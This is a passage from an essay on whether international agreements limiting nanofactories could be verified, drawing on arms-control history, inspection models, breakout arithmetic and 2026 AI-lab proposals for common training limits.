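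In terms of the race models, a team would gain almost nothing by choosing a free-living replicator over a nanofactory. The replicator is harder to build, so a state in a hurry would probably choose the nanofactory, which is also safer. The incentive could change once several states had the technology. Gubrud expected rival fleets to look for raw material in the oceans, and a weapon that could refuel and copy itself at sea would not depend on supply lines that an enemy could cut. Its designers would have deliberately given it most of the abilities on the Center's list. If its controls failed, the result would be much closer to the accident Drexler first described.

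Ordinary failures seem more likely. A state that skipped testing might produce a million faulty weapons before anyone found the fault, since its factories would copy a design error as quickly as a good design. Automatic weapons and factories might also react to false alarms. A government that relied on AI to design its products would also take on the risks of the AI race. The accidents at Mayak and Sverdlovsk suggest that all these dangers would be worse in a secret programme, where few outsiders could question the precautions.

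Delaying for safety would abruptly become a greater disadvantage once the first nanofactory worked. Before that, six weeks of extra testing would put a state six weeks behind in research that might take many years. If factories then doubled every three days, a rival that had not waited those six weeks could be fourteen doublings ahead, with about 16,000 times as much machinery. States would therefore lose the least ground by settling their safety rules while they were still doing research. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect openness about progress to make a race safer at that stage.

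## Whether an agreement could be verified and would hold

Even if states agreed on limits before anyone had a working nanofactory, each would want proof that the others were complying. Governments have usually found that such proof is hard to get or that it is dangerous to let others have it.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arms races. Both sides should prefer a deal that gives them the same result for less money, yet such deals are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because an honest government could prove it was complying by giving the other side enough access. They argue that governments refuse that access because inspectors would also see things that would help an attacker,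 such as where a base is weakly defended.

An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but don't give the inspecting state so much of an advantage that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states will go on arming even though both lose by it.

The faster a state could arm, the more closely others have to watch it. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, which leaves out the discounting of future gains, a deal deters cheating if

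[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, τ is the chance that the check exposes an unfinished effort, S is what the cheat loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the effort has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding between checks, an 11 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the chance of exposure has to be 33 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, 88 per cent.

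Coe and Vaynman conclude that when inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however quickly a state could arm. In such cases, perfect monitoring would leave neither side worse off than it would be without a deal. This result may not apply to atomically precise manufacturing, because the model assumes that a state can gain only a little before its rival has a chance to react. If machines doubled every few hours, a state that cheated might gain a great deal before the other government had met to discuss the news.

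Iraq is their clearest example of inspections that threatened the state being inspected. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the office that had concealed the programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

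The explanation fits Iraq well, but governments can exaggerate the danger of inspections, or use it as an excuse to refuse a deal they do not want. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades, until its political leaders concluded in the mid-1980s that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

### Limits that rivals could check from outside

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. It had no inspectors. The British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because outsiders could watch the slow work in the shipyards, as they could before 1914. Spies could not detect a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the extra weight would not change the balance of power.

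The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but did not agree on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so a rival could not learn much by counting bombers. France wanted inspectors. Allied inspectors had already policed German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the inspections had been effective. But Britain refused to let inspectors into its own depots because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have had less reason to rely on Britain's promise to defend it. A nanofactory is much more like an aircraft factory than a battleship, because it too could switch from making civilian goods to making weapons.

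Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could also have limited mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have easily recognised cheating, but every country would have had to do without cars and lorries. A complete ban on machines that copy themselves would work in the same way. Countries would give up very little by accepting it today, because no such machines exist, but they would give up a great deal once people depended on them.

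The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964, when satellites were not yet good enough to check one. By 1972 satellites were good enough for the two governments to agree on limits without admitting inspectors. They froze their numbers of missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each side to two small missile-defence sites. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

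The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, but satellites could not count the warheads on each missile. Both countries then added thousands of warheads. Their treaty on missile defence did better and lasted 30 years. Neither side could easily hide the large radars that a national defence would need, and these took years to build. The treaty ended in 2002 because the United States openly withdrew. Steinbruner and Gallagher (2004), in *Prospects for Security Transformation*, called the treaty the centrepiece of the legal limits on the two nuclear arsenals and thought its loss left Russia and China steadily less confident in their deterrents.

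### Limits that needed inspectors

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would be free to go anywhere, and no country would be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and, according to Trager's *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

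Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines, factories and laboratories to a body it expected the Americans to dominate, while the Americans still had the bomb. This was a severe case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. But Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused even a safer system of inspection. The CIA had doubts about inspection too, warning in 1951 that the more thoroughly inspectors searched for Soviet violations, the more American secrets they were likely to expose.

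If one state has the first nanofactory, its rivals will be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. An agreement would require them to open their laboratories to a country that could already build an arsenal. The single worldwide programme proposed by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology resembles the international authority in the Baruch Plan, and rivals would probably object to it for the same reason, unless governments set it up before anyone built a nanofactory.

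The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, had no inspectors. Trager suggests that some powerful countries thought germ weapons less effective than others they already had, so they cared less about catching cheats. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that supposedly made medicines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. A defector also exposed much of Iraq's biological programme in 1995. In both cases the best evidence came from a defector, and governments can't rely on defections to reveal violations.

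In 2001 the United States ended negotiations on adding inspections to the convention, arguing that they would put its defensive research and its companies' secrets at risk without catching cheats. By that argument, inspections would fail both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

Trager thinks the convention has still been useful, because few countries want to be known for having biological weapons and scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. That stigma is reasonable protection against a weapon that most armies can do without, but it would be far too little if a single successful cheat could disarm everyone else.

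The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best evidence that governments can design inspections that expose fewer secrets. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors having that access to its own weapons plants. The two sides agreed instead to monitor fewer sites closely. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Each side knew the other could hide a few missiles, but a few would not have mattered much. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

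### Nuclear limits in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the two countries also lost the right to 18 inspections a year, though these had stopped in 2020. Russia has said it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does. Washington never formally answered, according to Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*.

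On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no time frame, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that they set out no steps to limit their arsenals. But President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

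Lewis suggests that each country simply promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By the latest figures, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, or 642 if China loaded all its launchers. No country would have to give anything up, and each could check the others' numbers by satellite. A limit on warheads would restrain China more, but it would need inspections beyond any that China has accepted. Like the agreements of 1922 and 1972, the proposal limits what outsiders can see and leaves out what matters more but is harder to check.

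### What inspectors of nanofactories could check

Before the first machine worked, inspectors would have only research laboratories to examine. They could ask for lists of projects, interview scientists and look for a team trying to make a machine that built its own parts. They would learn little from the equipment, because much of it has other uses. Companies would also resist showing their methods to inspectors from rival countries. But a state that found a secret laboratory at this stage would probably still have time to respond.

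**Large production sites** would be much easier to watch. Inspectors could put sensors at the gates, as they did at missile factories, or install sealed monitors of the kind Drexler describes in *Security without Dystopia*. A government would have little to fear from inspection at a site that made only houses and solar panels, but much more if its armed forces used the same site, so an agreement might require states to keep civilian and military production apart.

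Stockpiles of weapons would be a poor guide to what a state could soon build. Stores of purified feedstock and idle machinery might be better warning signs. Making 1,000 tonnes of machinery would take at least 1,000 tonnes of feedstock, or about 50 lorry loads. If a nanofactory could use a common industrial chemical as feedstock, a state that was cheating could probably hide that amount in ordinary trade.

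**Locks inside each nanofactory** would help mainly against thieves and terrorists. Trager cites as a precedent the American coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission, a technology the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Those locks protect a government from disobedient officers but don't restrain the government itself. A state that could build its own nanofactories could leave the locks out.

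Energy use is harder to disguise. The table keeps the earlier assumption that each kilogram of machinery takes 50 megajoules to build, and it assumes a doubling time of three days.

| Hidden machinery | Time until it passes 1,000 tonnes | Power it uses | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 60 days | 190 watts | A desktop computer |
| 1 tonne | 30 days | 190 kilowatts | 160 American homes |
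| 100 tonnes | 10 days | 19 megawatts | 16,000 American homes |
| 1,000 tonnes | None | 190 megawatts | 160,000 American homes |

Inspectors would have almost no chance of noticing the power used by a kilogram of machinery, and little chance with a tonne. A hundred tonnes would be difficult to hide, because a state that avoided the electricity grid would need about half a square kilometre of solar panels, or generators whose heat a satellite might detect. But by then the inspectors would have only ten days left. They would have less time if the state ran the machines inside a steelworks or data centre that already used a lot of power.

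### Breaking out in a month

Suppose a state hides one tonne of machinery that doubles every three days, and inspectors come once a month. If the state starts the machinery as soon as they leave, it will have just over 1,000 tonnes after ten doublings, at about the time they return. Nuclear inspectors work on roughly that schedule, since the IAEA aims to detect the theft or diversion of bomb-ready uranium or plutonium within about a month.

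Inspections would have to be more frequent than that, because governments also need time to study the evidence, argue about it and act. If inspectors return after T days and governments take another R days to respond, the hidden tonne could grow to 2^((T + R)/3) tonnes. Weekly inspections and a one-week response would limit it to about 25 tonnes. If the response took a month, the state could have about 1,300 tonnes even with daily inspections.

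A response within a month would be very fast by the standards of past disputes. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Governments could agree in advance how to respond to a breach, though an automatic response would make false alarms more dangerous.

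This calculation also assumes that the inspectors visit the right building. Suppose a tonne of machinery could be in any of 10,000 buildings and governments need a week to respond, which leaves 23 days for the search. Inspectors would have to search about 950 randomly chosen buildings a day to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. With a one-year doubling time, the hidden tonne would take ten years to reach 1,000 tonnes, and inspectors would have the same chance if they searched six buildings a day. Intelligence from spies or satellites would shorten the search in both cases, but fast doubling would still make the search far more difficult.

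Forcing a cheating state to start smaller would not help much. If inspections were so good that it could hide only a kilogram instead of a tonne, the world would gain 30 days.

A hidden 1,000 tonnes of nanofactories would matter less if other states already had their own. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret ones would make less difference. A thousand hidden tonnes might decide a war if nobody else had any nanofactories, but would add only 0.1 per cent to a legal industry of a million tonnes. The owner of a large legal industry could still switch it to weapons, but its rivals could do the same with theirs, so they would be in a much better position than a state that had kept a promise to build nothing.

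### The experience with 3D printers

Industrial 3D printers are the nearest thing to a nanofactory that inspectors already deal with. Nuclear weapons laboratories and civilian reactor companies use them to make complicated metal parts. In an ordinary workshop, an inspector may recognise a casting mould or special tool and guess what it is for. A printer needs neither, so an inspector learns much less from looking at one, and its owner can switch to another product by loading another file.

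Design files for 3D printers are harder to police than machinery. A government can stop a shipment of centrifuge parts at a border, but it may never notice an email containing their designs. A good file can also include much of the knowledge that a skilled machinist would otherwise need. In 2017 the US National Nuclear Security Administration warned that better printers could create new ways to acquire nuclear weapons.

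3D printers have not yet made nuclear inspection hopeless, mainly because they cannot make uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can concentrate on the few kinds of plant that produce those materials, however a country makes the other parts of a weapon. Automated machine tools raised similar fears before printers did and had little visible effect on relations between states. But a nanofactory could make missiles, drones or more nanofactories without any material as rare as uranium or plutonium, so inspectors could no longer keep their job manageable by concentrating on a few kinds of plant.

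Printers could also make inspection easier, because they are digital and can keep a record of everything they make. A nanofactory could do the same. An honest government could use these records to show that its programme was peaceful. Inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had altered the records, and they would have none from a machine they did not know existed.

### Choosing what to limit

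Proposals for verifying an AI agreement usually start with advanced computer chips and large data centres. Nanofactories may have no such bottleneck, so the AI companies' recent dispute over how to measure a dangerous model is a more useful comparison.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The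 Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

The number is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 fragments and the other into 1,600, their errors per fragment are 0.77 and 0.63. Only the second model would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Companies could correct for this by scoring whole passages instead of fragments, but they would also have to use the same passages, and at present each company tests its models on its own private computer code.

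Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December that the companies' scores were not comparable for this reason. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would restrict only the first stage of training. Companies could then put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and he thought this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4o scores 127. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

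His objection fits what happened after 1972, when the superpowers limited launchers and then competed in warheads. It would apply to nanofactories too. If an agreement limited only the mass of machinery, states would have a reason to speed up their machines, and halving the doubling time would cut the 30-day breakout to 15 days. If it limited only electricity, they would try to use less energy per kilogram. An agreement would probably need to limit several things, including the doubling time itself, which inspectors could check by watching a sample machine at work.

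OpenAI's restraint also shows why outside checks matter. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay named no outside body that could confirm the pause, so a rival that doubted them would have had little reason to pause as well.

### Which conditions would be met

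Successful agreements have tended to share several features, though none has had all of them. The table compares them with two kinds of nanofactory, one that doubles every year and one that doubles every three days.

| What has helped | Example | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see a breach | Battleships, missile silos | At large sites | Only in the last few days |
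| A breach takes longer than the response | Battleships, missile-defence radars | Yes | Only with a prepared response |
| Banned work looks unlike civilian work | Missile silos | No | No |
| A small breach changes little | Intermediate-range missiles | Yes | Only if others have large industries or a secure deterrent |
| Inspectors learn few other secrets | Intermediate-range missiles | Possible at civilian sites | Possible, but hidden sites need wide searches |

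An agreement therefore looks feasible if the machines are slow, because governments would have years to correct inspectors' mistakes. If the machines are fast, an agreement could probably limit large declared factories but could not give much assurance about hidden ones. The agreement would then depend on whether states could survive a breach, which in practice means whether their nuclear forces would still deter a state that cheated.

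Better technology might improve these odds. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to become easier as states get better at watching one another on their own, and satellites made the agreements of 1972 possible. They also suggest using a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, though, and the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq gave governments a good reason not to. An automated monitor that both sides had helped to build might be easier to trust than a team of foreign officials.

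Even a verifiable agreement needs parties that want it, and *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) argues that we first have to understand why adversaries negotiate at all. Rivals need not share a goal, as long as each thinks it is better off with the limit than without it. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things and still kept their treaty limits on missile defence for decades. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted that treaty for several reasons, including to gain an advantage. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible when one side wants to preserve the existing order and the other wants to overturn it.

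Arms agreements have often ended without any secret cheating, when a party openly withdrew. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the United States gave notice before it abandoned the limits on missile defence. An agreement on nanofactories would also have to survive open withdrawal. If both sides began with equal stocks and the machines doubled every three days, a rival could respond a day late without falling far behind. If the departing state had already hidden a much larger stock, its rival could be hopelessly behind from the first day.

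A ban on building any self-copying machine, even for civilian use, may be the easiest agreement to police if states adopt it before anyone has one. A single working machine would prove a breach, and states would give up only products they have never had. The ban would become harder to keep as the technology came closer and its benefits became more obvious. It would also have to cover small laboratories in many countries, and few governments are likely to accept inspections to stop a machine that may never work.
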